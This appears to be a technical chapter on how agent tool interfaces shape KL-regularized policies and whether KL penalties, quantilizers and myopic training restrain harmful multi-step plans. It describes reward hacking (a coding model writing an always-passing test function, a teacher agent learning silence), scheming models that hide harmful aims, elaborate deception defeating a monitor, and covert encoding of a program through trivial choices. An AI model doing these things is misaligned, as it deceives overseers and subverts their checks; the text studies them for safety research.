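A tool interface determines which operations an agent can choose, how likely the reference policy is to choose each one, and what text the model reads before choosing. Changing any of these can make a trained agent fail, even when the best policy stays the same or better results become possible. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* by Mu and colleagues gives the most detailed analysis.

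### Preferences among operations

An agent works through software, which many papers call a harness, that builds the prompt, lists the tools, turns the model's text into operations, and controls when to retry or stop. As before, an action is an operation, and its probability is the total probability of all the wordings that trigger it. That total depends on the model's input and on how the software parses its replies, so the same weights can give different policies through different interfaces. If the software prompts the model to check its work or try again, each request adds another decision.

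For two actions a and b in the same situation, the formula for the best policy gives

beta × ln( π(a)/π(b) ) = Q(a) − Q(b) + beta × ln( ref(a)/ref(b) )

Q, an action's long-term value, is its immediate reward plus the soft value of what follows. At the first step of the two-step example, Q is 1.85 beta higher for taking the step than for not taking it. Dividing this difference by beta and adding the reference's log odds, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, gives log odds of −0.35, or a 41.4% probability of taking the step, as before.

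A fully trained agent's preferences among actions reflect its interface, but an observer cannot tell how much of a preference comes from value and how much from the reference, because the policy's behaviour depends only on their sum. A policy trained with no reward would behave identically at this step if its reference already took the step 41.4% of the time. The observer also cannot tell from the preferences how good the interface is, because adding the same amount to the value of every action changes no decision.

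### The best attainable return and the policy's own losses

Mu and colleagues start from the earlier result that a policy falls short of the best one by beta times its KL divergence from it. For an interface, this gives

return = ceiling − mismatch

A policy's return, meaning its expected reward minus the KL penalty, equals a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the highest return any policy could get through the interface. The mismatch is the return the current policy loses by differing from the best policy, summed over the decisions it reaches. Training through a fixed interface can change only the mismatch, while a new interface can change both terms.

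Suppose a new interface for the two-step example adds an action that carries out both steps at once. The reference gives this action a probability of 0.05, taken from the actions that lead nowhere. The ceiling rises from 0.43 beta to 1.44 beta, and the best policy now completes the plan 78% of the time. A policy trained through the old interface never uses the new action, so it still completes the plan 35.5% of the time. Its return falls to 0.40 beta because it is now slightly further from the reference. A developer who compared the interfaces using only this policy would therefore choose the old one, even though the new one has a higher ceiling.

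As with the eleventh menu option in the earlier example, the ceiling rises only because the plan's joint probability under the reference policy has grown, here from 0.01 to 0.06.

### Six interfaces for small web tasks

To measure both terms exactly, Mu and colleagues used three tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages for testing agents. In two of them, the agent ticks the requested checkboxes and submits the form. In the third, it clicks five numbered tiles in order, but the remaining numbers disappear after the first click. The agent can make at most ten decisions and earns a reward of 1 only if it completes the task exactly. Beta is 0.1, and each decision discounts later rewards by 5%.

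Each prompt gave the model, Qwen3.5-2B, a menu of every available action, each with a one-token code, so its next-token probabilities gave the policy directly. The researchers turned each task into a finite graph of states, which let them solve for the best policy and compute exact policy gradients over all reachable states. The reference was a frozen copy of the base model, given the same prompts.

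| Interface | What it offers | Main difference from single clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Single clicks | One click or submission per decision | – |
| Batched clicks | Also every ordered pair of clicks as one action | Size of the available units |
| Automatic check | A program can block a wrong submission or tile click | Consequences of actions |
| Check tool | The agent may ask a program to check an action first | Extra actions |
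| Reviewer tool | The same, with advice from another language model | Extra actions |
| Added instructions | The same actions, with more guidance in the prompt | Reference only |

Training through each of the six interfaces reduced the squared error between the model's preferences and the best policy's by 69% to 90%. The learned preferences were also specific to the interface, since the model trained with a given interface had the smallest error under that interface.

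### When only the presentation changes

Mu and colleagues then took the model trained with single clicks and changed how its prompt presented the same information. They kept the actions, rewards and reference probabilities fixed, so the best policy and the ceiling stayed the same. The second column shows how often the model's most likely action changed.

| Presentation | Changed choices | Task success | Return |
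|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% | 0.423 |
| Fields of the observation in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% | −0.046 |
| Menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% | 0.415 |
| Action codes shifted by one place | 27.7% | 57.1% | 0.289 |
| Action codes in reverse order | 30.0% | 68.2% | 0.308 |
| Action codes shuffled | 25.3% | 67.6% | 0.328 |

Reversing the fields left the task instruction, page state and menu unchanged, so the drop to 19.2% comes entirely from how this model responds to the new layout, not from the KL penalty or the size of the actions. A developer who saw such a drop after regrouping an agent's tools could easily blame the new units when the prompt's layout caused it.

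The size of the drop may be specific to this setting. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on a single rigid format, with arbitrary codes for its actions, does little to make it learn a procedure that still works after reordering.

### Batched clicks

The batched interface changes the action units themselves. With five tiles, the agent has 30 options instead of 5, because it can now choose any of 25 ordered pairs as well as the single clicks. Each pair has its own code, so its reference probability need not equal the product of its two clicks' probabilities. Batching also reduces discounting. Clicking five tiles in three decisions instead of five raises the discounted reward from 0.81 to 0.90.

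The ceiling rose by only 0.012 on average over the three tasks. The longer menu still included single clicks, so the agent lost no options. The most likely reason for the small gain is that the reference policy spreads its probability over many useless pairs, which raises the penalty for choosing the right ones.

Mu and colleagues took the model trained with single clicks and trained two copies of it further, one with single clicks and one with batched clicks, for 1,024 updates each.

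| Model | Interface in the test | Success | Return | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | Single clicks | 85.0% | 0.423 | 0.015 |
| Before further training | Batched clicks | 72.9% | 0.313 | 0.137 |
| Further training with single clicks | Single clicks | 83.4% | 0.423 | 0.015 |
| Further training with batched clicks | Batched clicks | 88.2% | 0.431 | 0.019 |
| Further training with batched clicks | Single clicks | 78.3% | 0.386 | 0.051 |

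Batching clicks initially hurt performance because the mismatch rose about ten times as much as the ceiling. Further training removed most of the new mismatch. The final return was 0.008 above the original, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.014, so the larger units helped slightly. The interval accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs.

Like a robot's action chunk, a batch of tool calls commits the agent to later actions before it sees the result of the first, which does little harm when pages are predictable. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), agents that operate desktop and web software learned to batch selectively. During reinforcement learning, they went from about one tool call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, which shortened their attempts by 33% to 45% at the same level of performance. They batched predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format,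 but not actions whose results depended on the network or needed a visual check. The paper attributes the change to a limit on the number of steps, since attempts that ran out of steps earned less reward. A policy can therefore learn how many actions to take per decision, even if the designer never adds a batch action to its tools.

### Nine changes that looked harmful

A model trained with one of the six interfaces can be moved to another in 30 ways. In 22 of these moves, the model's return fell before any further training. In 13 of those 22, the maximum possible return with the new interface did not exceed the model's original return, so further training could not have produced a gain. Mu and colleagues trained the model further in the other nine. All changes in the table are relative to the original model with its original interface.

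| From | To | Ceiling | Return before further training | Return after further training | Success after further training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batched clicks | Added instructions | +0.068 | −0.054 | +0.085 | +9.0 |
| Single clicks | Added instructions | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.085 | +8.7 |
| Check tool | Batched clicks | +0.078 | −0.040 | +0.083 | +11.7 |
| Reviewer tool | Batched clicks | +0.075 | −0.040 | +0.071 | +12.6 |
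| Automatic check | Added instructions | +0.038 | −0.018 | +0.045 | −0.5 |
| Batched clicks | Automatic check | +0.030 | −0.055 | +0.042 | +9.8 |
| Single clicks | Batched clicks | +0.012 | −0.110 | +0.008 | +3.1 |
| Reviewer tool | Check tool | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Batched clicks | Single clicks | −0.012 | −0.060 | −0.002 | −2.5 |

All seven changes that raised the ceiling increased the final return, and the two that lowered it did not. This is partly arithmetic, because a policy that gets close enough to a higher ceiling must have a higher return. The experiment showed that ordinary training did get close enough, leaving a mismatch of at most 0.019 in every case. For eight of the changes, the researchers recorded a prediction of the gain in advance, based on the ceilings and the mismatch of a model trained through the new interface from the start. The prediction had a rank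 correlation of 0.95 with the actual gains, while the initial loss was a poor guide, at 0.17. A developer who already had a model trained through the new interface would hardly need the prediction, but the change in ceiling alone still had a correlation of 0.86.

Adding instructions to the single-click interface raised the ceiling more than batching did, without changing the available actions. Instructions improve the reference policy because the base model acts more sensibly after reading them. If they raised the reference probability of each step in the two-step example from 0.1 to 0.2, the plan's KL penalty would fall from 4.61 to 3.22 nats, and the best policy would follow the plan 69% of the time instead of 35.5%. Part of such a gain in return comes from the smaller penalty rather than better performance. For example, return rose but task success fell slightly in going from the automatic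 check to added instructions.

The ceilings also imply that the optional check tool made things worse, even though the agent could ignore it. The first and last entries for batched clicks put the ceiling with the tool about 0.066 below that of single clicks. Adding actions leaves less reference probability for the useful ones, as the ninety useless options did in the earlier example with a uniform reference, so even an unused tool can lower the ceiling for a KL-regularized agent.

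### Coding agents and the number of decisions

Coding agents can write any command, so nobody can compute their best policy. Mu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a substitute for that policy to estimate ceiling and mismatch for five coding interfaces. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B with fixed weights, and its own behaviour was the reference. The researchers sorted actions into 13 broad categories, such as inspecting files or running commands, and compared the two models' choices on three tasks. The accuracy figures cover all 39 tasks of Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line problems.

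| Interface | Decisions per attempt | Estimated ceiling | Estimated mismatch | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 4.9 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.6 | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 8.6 | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% |
| Pi coding-agent | 6.6 | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% |
| DeepAgents | 14.2 | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% |

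The difference between the two estimates puts the interfaces in the same order as their accuracy, which neither estimate does alone. This is weak evidence because there are only five interfaces, the top two differ by 0.001, and accuracy varied by several points between runs. The values of the difference are also unreliable. With the agent as its own reference, the exact difference would equal its success rate, which cannot be negative.

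DeepAgents and Terminus-2 have similar mismatches per decision, about 0.030 and 0.027, but the model makes nearly three times as many decisions through DeepAgents. If DeepAgents only divided the same choices into smaller steps, the chain rule implies that the total divergence from the best policy would stay the same and each step would contribute less. The similar figures per decision therefore suggest that DeepAgents requires additional choices. Its decision count includes calls for summaries, subagents and retries, each of which gives the model another opportunity to go wrong.

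### Training across interfaces

Other work from 2026 confirms on larger tasks that agents come to depend on one interface. In *Orchard* (2026), coding models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of problems through the interface they had trained with and 19.0% to 28.0% through a different one. In *DCAS* (2026), a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model solved 8.4% of problems through the OpenCode interface, while its base model solved 18.4%. The fine-tuned model did worse because OpenCode could not parse most of its tool calls.

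*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge of the task from skill with the interface. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one on tasks that require several rounds of function calls. Training on successful attempts through one interface cut success through another from 33.5% to 0.1%. In a second experiment, the model initially succeeded 44.6% of the time through its native function-call format. Training on demonstrations in other formats lowered this to 8.5%. Practice with the native format on tasks whose instructions already spelled out the solution gave 32.5%. Combining the two raised success to 58.8%, so the model had learned the tasks from the other formats but could not use that knowledge through the native one without the practice.

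Reinforcement learning did less damage in the same study. When Lee and colleagues trained through one interface using GRPO without a KL penalty, success through the others stayed roughly at or above its previous level. But Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found a case where reinforcement learning did harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks with 13 briefly described tools, then merged these into five tools that took the operation as a parameter. The operations stayed the same, but success fell to 2.7%, below the untrained model's 13.5%. With a different training algorithm, giving the model detailed tool descriptions and extra information at each step during training reduced the drop from 47.8 points to 17.3.

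Some software accepts slightly malformed tool calls during training, which hides this problem. The developer Armin Ronacher points out that such calls can still earn the reward, so training does little to reduce them. In the terms used here, a tolerant parser treats the malformed and correct calls as wordings of one action, while a stricter interface treats the malformed call as a failure.

Some developers now vary the interface during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that training on more tool-call formats, with the same amount of data, improved results on a coding benchmark. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training with many small interfaces built from interchangeable parts, so that the agent's strategies do not depend on one implementation.

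Training through several interfaces may not help a model use a new one. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts through four interfaces. Success through those interfaces rose by an estimated 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on how they normalized rewards, while the best and worst interfaces differed by 7.13 points. They found no significant gain through a fifth, unfamiliar interface. The model's mix of searching, editing and testing also differed far more between interfaces than it changed during training. The model solved few problems before training and learned only from recorded attempts, so training that collects new attempts may achieve more.

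Another option is to alternate between training the model and searching for a better interface for it, as *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does. On mathematics problems, the search barely helped the original model but became effective after a little training. Across three kinds of task, alternating scored 7.7 to 24.4 percentage points higher than changing only the model or only the interface.

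## Does the penalty also hold back harmful multi-step plans?

The KL penalty on a plan depends only on how likely the reference policy is to carry it out, not on whether the plan is harmful. It therefore holds back a harmful plan that requires many choices, each unlikely under the reference policy. It does little against a harmful plan that requires only one unlikely choice, after which the reference policy would continue the plan anyway.

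### One odd choice or many

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum question with replies, contains both the hope that the penalty prevents harmful plans and the main objection to it. A system that only maximizes a score might get someone out of a burning building by blowing the building up. The questioner suggests that modern training makes such results rarer because it limits how far a policy's action probabilities can move. A strategy the model has never carried out successfully then stays unlikely, even if it would score well. The questioner concedes that this only lowers the risk, and that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions.

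One objection, raised in a reply, is that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it keeps the text natural but does little to restrain long-term plans. On this view, a model can write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead to reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

A sequence-level penalty covers the whole plan, but the objection still holds for many harmful plans. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the reference takes the first with probability 0.001. If each later step follows naturally, with probability 0.9, a policy that always follows the plan has a KL divergence of 7.9 nats from the reference. If each later step has a probability of only 0.01, the divergence is 48 nats. At a beta of 0.04, with a reward of 1 for the plan and 0 for anything else, the best policy follows the plan almost every time when the later steps are likely,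 and about once in 14 billion attempts when they are unlikely.

Fluent reasoning that ends in a reward hack resembles the first plan. Once the text has argued for the hack, the reference policy may well give it high probability, so only the shift towards that argument incurs a large penalty. A local penalty offers even less protection.

### When a harmful plan competes with a good one

Harmful plans usually compete with honest ones that also earn some reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that if the reference model assigns equal probability to two outputs, the measured reward alone determines which one the trained model favors, even when the worse output scores higher.

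Suppose the plan in the two-step example, with a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 4 beta, has a harmful rival:

| Rival's reference probability | Rival's reward | Best policy: good plan | Best policy: rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 beta | 34.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.001 | 6 beta | 28.2% | 20.8% |
| 0.001 | 8 beta | 12.1% | 66.0% |
| 0.000001 | 8 beta | 35.5% | 0.2% |

When the two plans have equal rewards, as in the first row, raising beta makes both rarer but leaves the good plan ten times as likely as the other.

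*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a result that fits this calculation. It trained a model to write programs and counted a response as a hack if it gave a wrong solution and defined its own test function that always passed. Without regularization, the hacking rate reached 49.8% when the prompt began with the "Programmer" prefix used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prefix. The paper's own regularizer, PPR, suppressed hacking and kept the accuracy gain. If a hack and a correct program earn the same reward, a KL penalty strong enough to keep the hack rare also keeps the model from learning correct programs that were just as rare before training.

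Other recent work also finds the penalty imprecise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares it with a method that favours flat regions, where small parameter changes have little effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate. This method achieved a higher win rate than the penalty in training from human feedback, kept a mathematics model from focusing too much on answer format, and prevented reward hacking when another language model judged the answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual token-level penalty with a constraint on a compressed internal representation, which gives the policy more freedom.

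The hack in the programming experiment takes essentially one decision, so it tests the case where the penalty should be weakest. The experiment gives no evidence about harmful plans that need many unusual choices.

### What an uncertain imitator allows

The reference policy is usually an imitator, a model trained to predict what people write, and it gives some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a policy can therefore stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. If people never press a button and the imitator presses it one time in a thousand, a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

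Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs start with more weight. Any program that predicts people well can be copied with one added clause, which switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward once some unprecedented event occurs. The copy and the original make the same predictions until that event, so no demonstration is evidence for the original over the copy. The copy has a lower weight only because the clause makes it longer.

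If the clause takes 20 bits, the copies have about a millionth of the originals' weight. A policy that makes the switch then accumulates at most about 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats of KL, however many actions it takes afterwards. At a beta of 0.04, that is a penalty of at most about 0.55. The total stays bounded because the switch is a single unlikely decision, after which the imitator increasingly predicts the new behaviour.

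More data helps very little. The imitator learns what people do after more kinds of events, but simple unprecedented events remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy can have a small KL penalty, but concluding that the policy is dangerous requires a further premise. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent could get nearly maximal reward by taking control of its own reward signal, and that this strategy is simple to describe. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build, so the theorem applies to real language models only by analogy.

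To test the analogy, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, served as the reference and wrote the student's lines. The reward was the sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). An ordinary penalty was hard to tune because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a rewarding strategy, but a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore capped the policy's total divergence at a fixed budget for each 256-token episode.

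With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and the teacher's silence leaves room for many such replies. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The teacher also used part of the budget to switch once from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to change the spacing, and it settled into silence only some of the time.

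GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Lengthening the conversation with the same total KL budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence less common, and in the 20-nat case silence became more common. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

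A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something the reference does once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. According to Lambert, the controller that kept Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful-story policy near 10 nats changes beta by at most 2% per update. A KL target like this also works as a budget, and a policy can use it on a single switch in behavior.

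The experiment confirms that when the penalty is measured against a language model, a long run of odd behaviour can add little to the penalty after a start that adds a lot. It does not confirm the argument that maximizing reward is itself simple, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its reward. The experiment also included only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

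The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of them. If one model assigns an action a probability of 0.2 and another assigns it zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As long as the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would depend on people being available to answer.

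### Comparing each step with what a person would do next

Another proposal changes what the reference predicts after the first odd choice. People continue the AI's unfinished outputs as well and as safely as they can, and a model trained to imitate these continuations serves as the reference for the KL penalty. After a harmful first step, this reference predicts what a careful person would do if they took over the task, which is often to undo the damage.

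This could turn the ten-step plan with the small penalty into the one with the large penalty. If a person taking over would continue the plan only 1% of the time at each step, its penalty would rise from 7.9 to 48 nats.

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine tuning*, a write-up of ideas by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, explains how to train such an imitator even from a schemer, a model that deliberately hides harmful aims. A schemer trained only on complete human answers could behave well while imitating them but badly once it noticed that an AI had written the text so far. If it served as the reference, it could then give harmful continuations a high probability, and the penalty would discourage the policy from moving away from them.

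The remedy is to include training texts that the AI begins and people continue for perhaps 200 words. The model then cannot easily tell whether it is in training, because AI-written beginnings appear there too. According to a conjecture in the write-up, if people did this for 1% of a billion tasks, the model would deliberately fail on at most about one task in ten million. The procedure closely resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects an imitator in situations the imitator itself reaches.

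With such a reference, the penalty should work best against failures that take a lot of optimization, such as an elaborate deception combined with an input that defeats a monitoring system, because a person would be extremely unlikely to write either by accident.

The reference is limited to human ability, so a good strategy that no person would continue also incurs a large penalty at every step. The write-up acknowledges that reinforcement learning may be necessary for high performance. The method also needs a steady supply of capable people, who may struggle to continue text that no person would have begun. A weaker, trusted model could serve as the reference instead, but its poor predictions would penalize good work too.

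Harm may also come early in an output. If the AI's first lines of code import an insecure package, a person who takes over after those lines may just continue the code. The penalty still applies to the import, but that is one decision, and the penalty for it may be small.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the probability of each plan separately, whereas a KL penalty limits an average. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected score and samples at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

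An action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets zero probability. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, a disaster that the trusted policy causes once in a million attempts happens at most once in 100,000. The limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. Among all policies under the same limit on each action, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

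*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone choosing by a faulty measure of quality might take the rotten one. The paper also raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from, which Cohen and colleagues study.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10 = 2.3 nats from the trusted policy, but a divergence of 2.3 nats does not guarantee that no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely. A policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to 20%, because the divergence is an average and can all come from one outcome. The exponential formula does limit how much more likely each outcome can become if rewards are bounded, but the limit is loose when beta is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit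 is a factor of 10 at a beta of 0.43 and a factor of 72 billion at 0.04.

The tenfold limit also applies to good plans. The ten-step plan from the first section has a joint reference probability of one in ten billion, so the policy could give it a probability of at most one in a billion. A developer who wants the system to do something that people almost never do, such as curing a disease, must choose a tiny q and accept a correspondingly weak limit on harm.

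### Quantilizing at every step

The guarantee depends on choosing once among whole plans. If a system instead quantilizes at each step, the factors multiply:

| Procedure | Largest factor for any plan | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among whole plans, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 nats |
| Ten successive choices, q = 0.1 each | 10 billion | 23 nats |
| Ten successive choices, q = 0.794 each | 10 | 2.3 nats |

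In the second row, the probability of a harmful plan of ten steps, each with a probability of 0.1, could rise from one in ten billion to certainty. To keep the total over all ten steps within the original limit, the system could exclude only the bottom 21% at each step.

Blockwise decoding, which repeatedly samples several continuations and keeps the best, has the same property. Taking the best of N samples makes any one output at most N times as likely, and this limit multiplies across steps. Taking the best of nine at each step, which completed the two-step plan 37.5% of the time, can therefore make a plan up to 81 times as likely over two steps and about 3.5 billion times as likely over ten. These large increases allow repeated selection to find rare good plans with few samples, but it can find rare harmful plans just as easily.

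Per-step limits would be enough if the harm from each step added up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, makes a generalized version of this assumption and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with many steps. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty at each step, and the expected total of these penalties is bounded under the trusted policy.

The assumption fails when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trivial choices, such as whether to capitalize a file name, and the trusted policy picks each option with probability 0.5. No single choice is harmful, but together they could encode a 1,000-bit program that another computer runs. Quantilizing each choice with q = 0.5 allows the agent to write any such program. Under a sequence-level KL penalty, an agent that always wrote the same program would be penalized for 693 nats of divergence from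 the trusted policy.

One proposed remedy applies the quantile to whole plans but generates the plan one action at a time. Each action is sampled with the probability that the whole-plan quantilizer gives it after the earlier actions, so by the chain rule the tenfold limit still holds. Critics reply that exact factorizations of this kind are rare, and that a practical system would use an approximate one, whose errors might let the step factors multiply again. Defenders expect that approximate factorizations will often be good enough. They also suggest correcting the errors by rejection sampling, which discards some of the sampled plans so that the rest have the right probabilities.

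The chain rule guarantees that an exact factorization exists, so the dispute is about computing it. The probability of a first action depends on how many of its continuations end up in the top fraction, so computing that probability takes the same kind of lookahead that soft values require. For q = 0.1, a system can avoid the calculation by sampling whole plans until one is in the top fraction, which takes about ten samples on average. For q = 10⁻¹⁰, it would take about ten billion, which is infeasible. The system must also score plans without carrying them out and predict how the world will respond as each plan unfolds.

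### Quantilization in practice

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization in three simulated environments, each with a faulty reward. Carey ranked recordings of whole episodes by this reward and trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-ranked ones, so the method selected at the level of plans.

| Environment | Reward given to the agent | What the optimizer did | Best quantilizer compared with plain imitation |
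|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimizers on the true objective in all three environments. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where the recordings with the most forward lean also showed better hopping. Beating imitation is the more demanding test because imitation is already safe by the same standard.

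Carey also found that the guarantee is useful only when the harm the reward leaves out can be unlimited but the benefit it leaves out is limited. If the harm is limited and the benefit is not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee, and if both can be unlimited, only imitation has one. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball met the condition for a useful guarantee, and quantilization did not help there. The learned policies were approximations trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, which may explain why the results did not follow the theory.

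### Rewards with rare, extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail when a reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true value plus error. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies have arbitrarily high measured reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

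For example, suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A policy could raise the chance of an error above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the expected reward and only about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. If the chance of such an error fell exponentially, as e^(−t), raising it to one in 100,000 would add about 10 nats to the KL divergence.

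The policy in this example behaves exactly like the reference in almost every attempt, so it produces almost no additional true value. But if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as beta approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The reward distributions looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would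 have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

The theorem also has limits, several of which Kwa and colleagues point out. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one, prevents the problem, but bounding can cause unintended behaviour when true value has extreme highs, as it may in trading. The extreme policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and whether training reaches them depends on the training dynamics. The reassuring result for light tails assumes that error and true value are independent, which is probably false for real reward models.

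Another reply is that training would have to sample these enormous rewards to learn from them, so a developer could spot them as outliers. This is convincing for current methods, but it would not apply to a future system that could work out where the extreme rewards lie before receiving one.

### Removing the credit for later rewards

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization is probably not an efficient safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning even where planning is useful. The report describes a more targeted alternative, in which outcomes beyond a short horizon don't affect training and an overseer's approval guides each step. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method avoided multi-step reward hacking by language-model agents, including in test-driven software development.

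This method is designed to use the suppression described in an earlier section, which lowered the two-step plan's probability from 35.5% to 8.6%. For a good plan, the overseer can restore the missing credit by approving the first step. If that approval is worth 1.85 beta, the first step's soft value, the policy again completes the plan 35.5% of the time. A harmful plan stays at 8.6% unless the overseer approves of its first step.

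The overseer therefore has to recognize which early steps lead to good outcomes, and a good plan that nobody can evaluate in advance remains as unlikely as a harmful one. The method also does not protect against single-step hacks, such as the test function that always passes.
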